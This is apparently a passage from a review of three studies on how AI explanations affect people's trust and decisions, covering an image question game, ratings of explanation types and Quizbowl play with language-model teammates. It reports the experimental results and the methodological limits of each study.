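Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Explain That?*, tested explanations in a game like Twenty Questions. The player had to find a secret image among five similar ones by asking a model questions about it. The model often answered wrongly, so the player had to decide which answers to believe. In the main experiment, 69 crowdworkers played 1,469 games. They won 69.29 percent of games with explanations and 61 to 65 percent without, depending on which games count as the baseline.

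The most helpful explanation was a set of the model's answers to related questions, which raised the win rate from 64.54 to 71.48 percent. Heat maps alone made no significant difference. Related answers can reveal a mistake. If they mention a bathroom, for example, a player may suspect that the model has confused a sink with a toilet. But the related answers also supply extra facts about the images, so players could win more often without understanding the model any better. Letting another group ask a few extra questions would help separate these effects.

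Explanations were particularly useful when most of the model's answers were wrong but at least one explanation was good. Wrong explanations lowered the win rate. A misleading list of candidates could do similar harm, even if the model's final answer is correct.

### What people rate as a good explanation

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) tested seven types of explanation and no explanation on separate groups, with 286 people in total. Each person answered 14 multiple-choice questions about short stories with advice from a virtual agent, which was wrong on five questions. They then completed a 30-item questionnaire about the agent's explanations and another about their trust in the agent. The table gives average ratings for five of the eight groups.

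| Explanation | Explainability | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| What would have to change for a different answer | 177 | 64.7 |
| Similar past cases | 172 | 66.2 |
| Share of experts who chose each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| None | 158 | 63.1 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

Of these explanations, probabilities are the closest to a ranked list with scores, and people rated them significantly lower than every other type. The shares of expert votes also gave each option a percentage but scored 21 points higher, perhaps because people find a vote easier to understand than a probability.

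The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy, trust or how often people followed the advice. People who gave higher explainability ratings tended to trust the agent more (a correlation of 0.56), but the correlation between those ratings and accuracy was only 0.15, so people can rate a method highly even if it doesn't help them much.

The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, including convincing ones for the wrong answers. This kept their quality consistent, but no model produced them, so the study measured plausibility and could not measure faithfulness or how well people could predict a model's behavior.

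### Trust in language-model teammates

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied Quizbowl with 16 newer AI teammates, built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 24 games, 23 experienced players gave their own answer to each bonus question, then saw answers, confidence scores and written explanations from two AI teammates before choosing a final answer.

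The players' accuracy rose from 42.8 percent on their first answers to 81.7 percent on their final answers. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have scored 59.4 percent, and always picking the better one would have scored 77.6 percent, so the players did more than copy the AI answers.

Players rarely gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one (1.7 percent) or failed to adopt an AI's right answer when their own was wrong (3.9 percent). But when one AI agreed with their wrong answer, they failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5 percent of the time. Confidence scores were little help with disagreements. Decisions based on the scores were right 52.3 percent of the time, though players relied on them in only about 2 percent of cases.

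The game also tested prediction with another type of question, in which the AI teammates could buzz on their own and a team could mute one before hearing its answer. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, although only 9 percent of the decisions came at the best moment. Players also got better at choosing between AI teammates that disagreed, improving from 27.1 percent right to 75.0 percent as the rounds went on. As in the image-question study, people seem to have learned about the models by seeing how they answered.

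People did not always choose the explanations most likely to be right. Signs that the AI had understood the question best predicted whether its answer was correct, while quotations better predicted which answer players would choose. Explanations that cited specific clues predicted both well, and players abandoned wrong answers 12 percent more often when they saw these explanations. The researchers did not assign explanations at random, so clearer clues may have made some questions easier both to answer and to explain. A controlled test could show people the same candidates with and without the supporting clues, and measure whether the clues lead them to accept more right candidates without also accepting more wrong ones.
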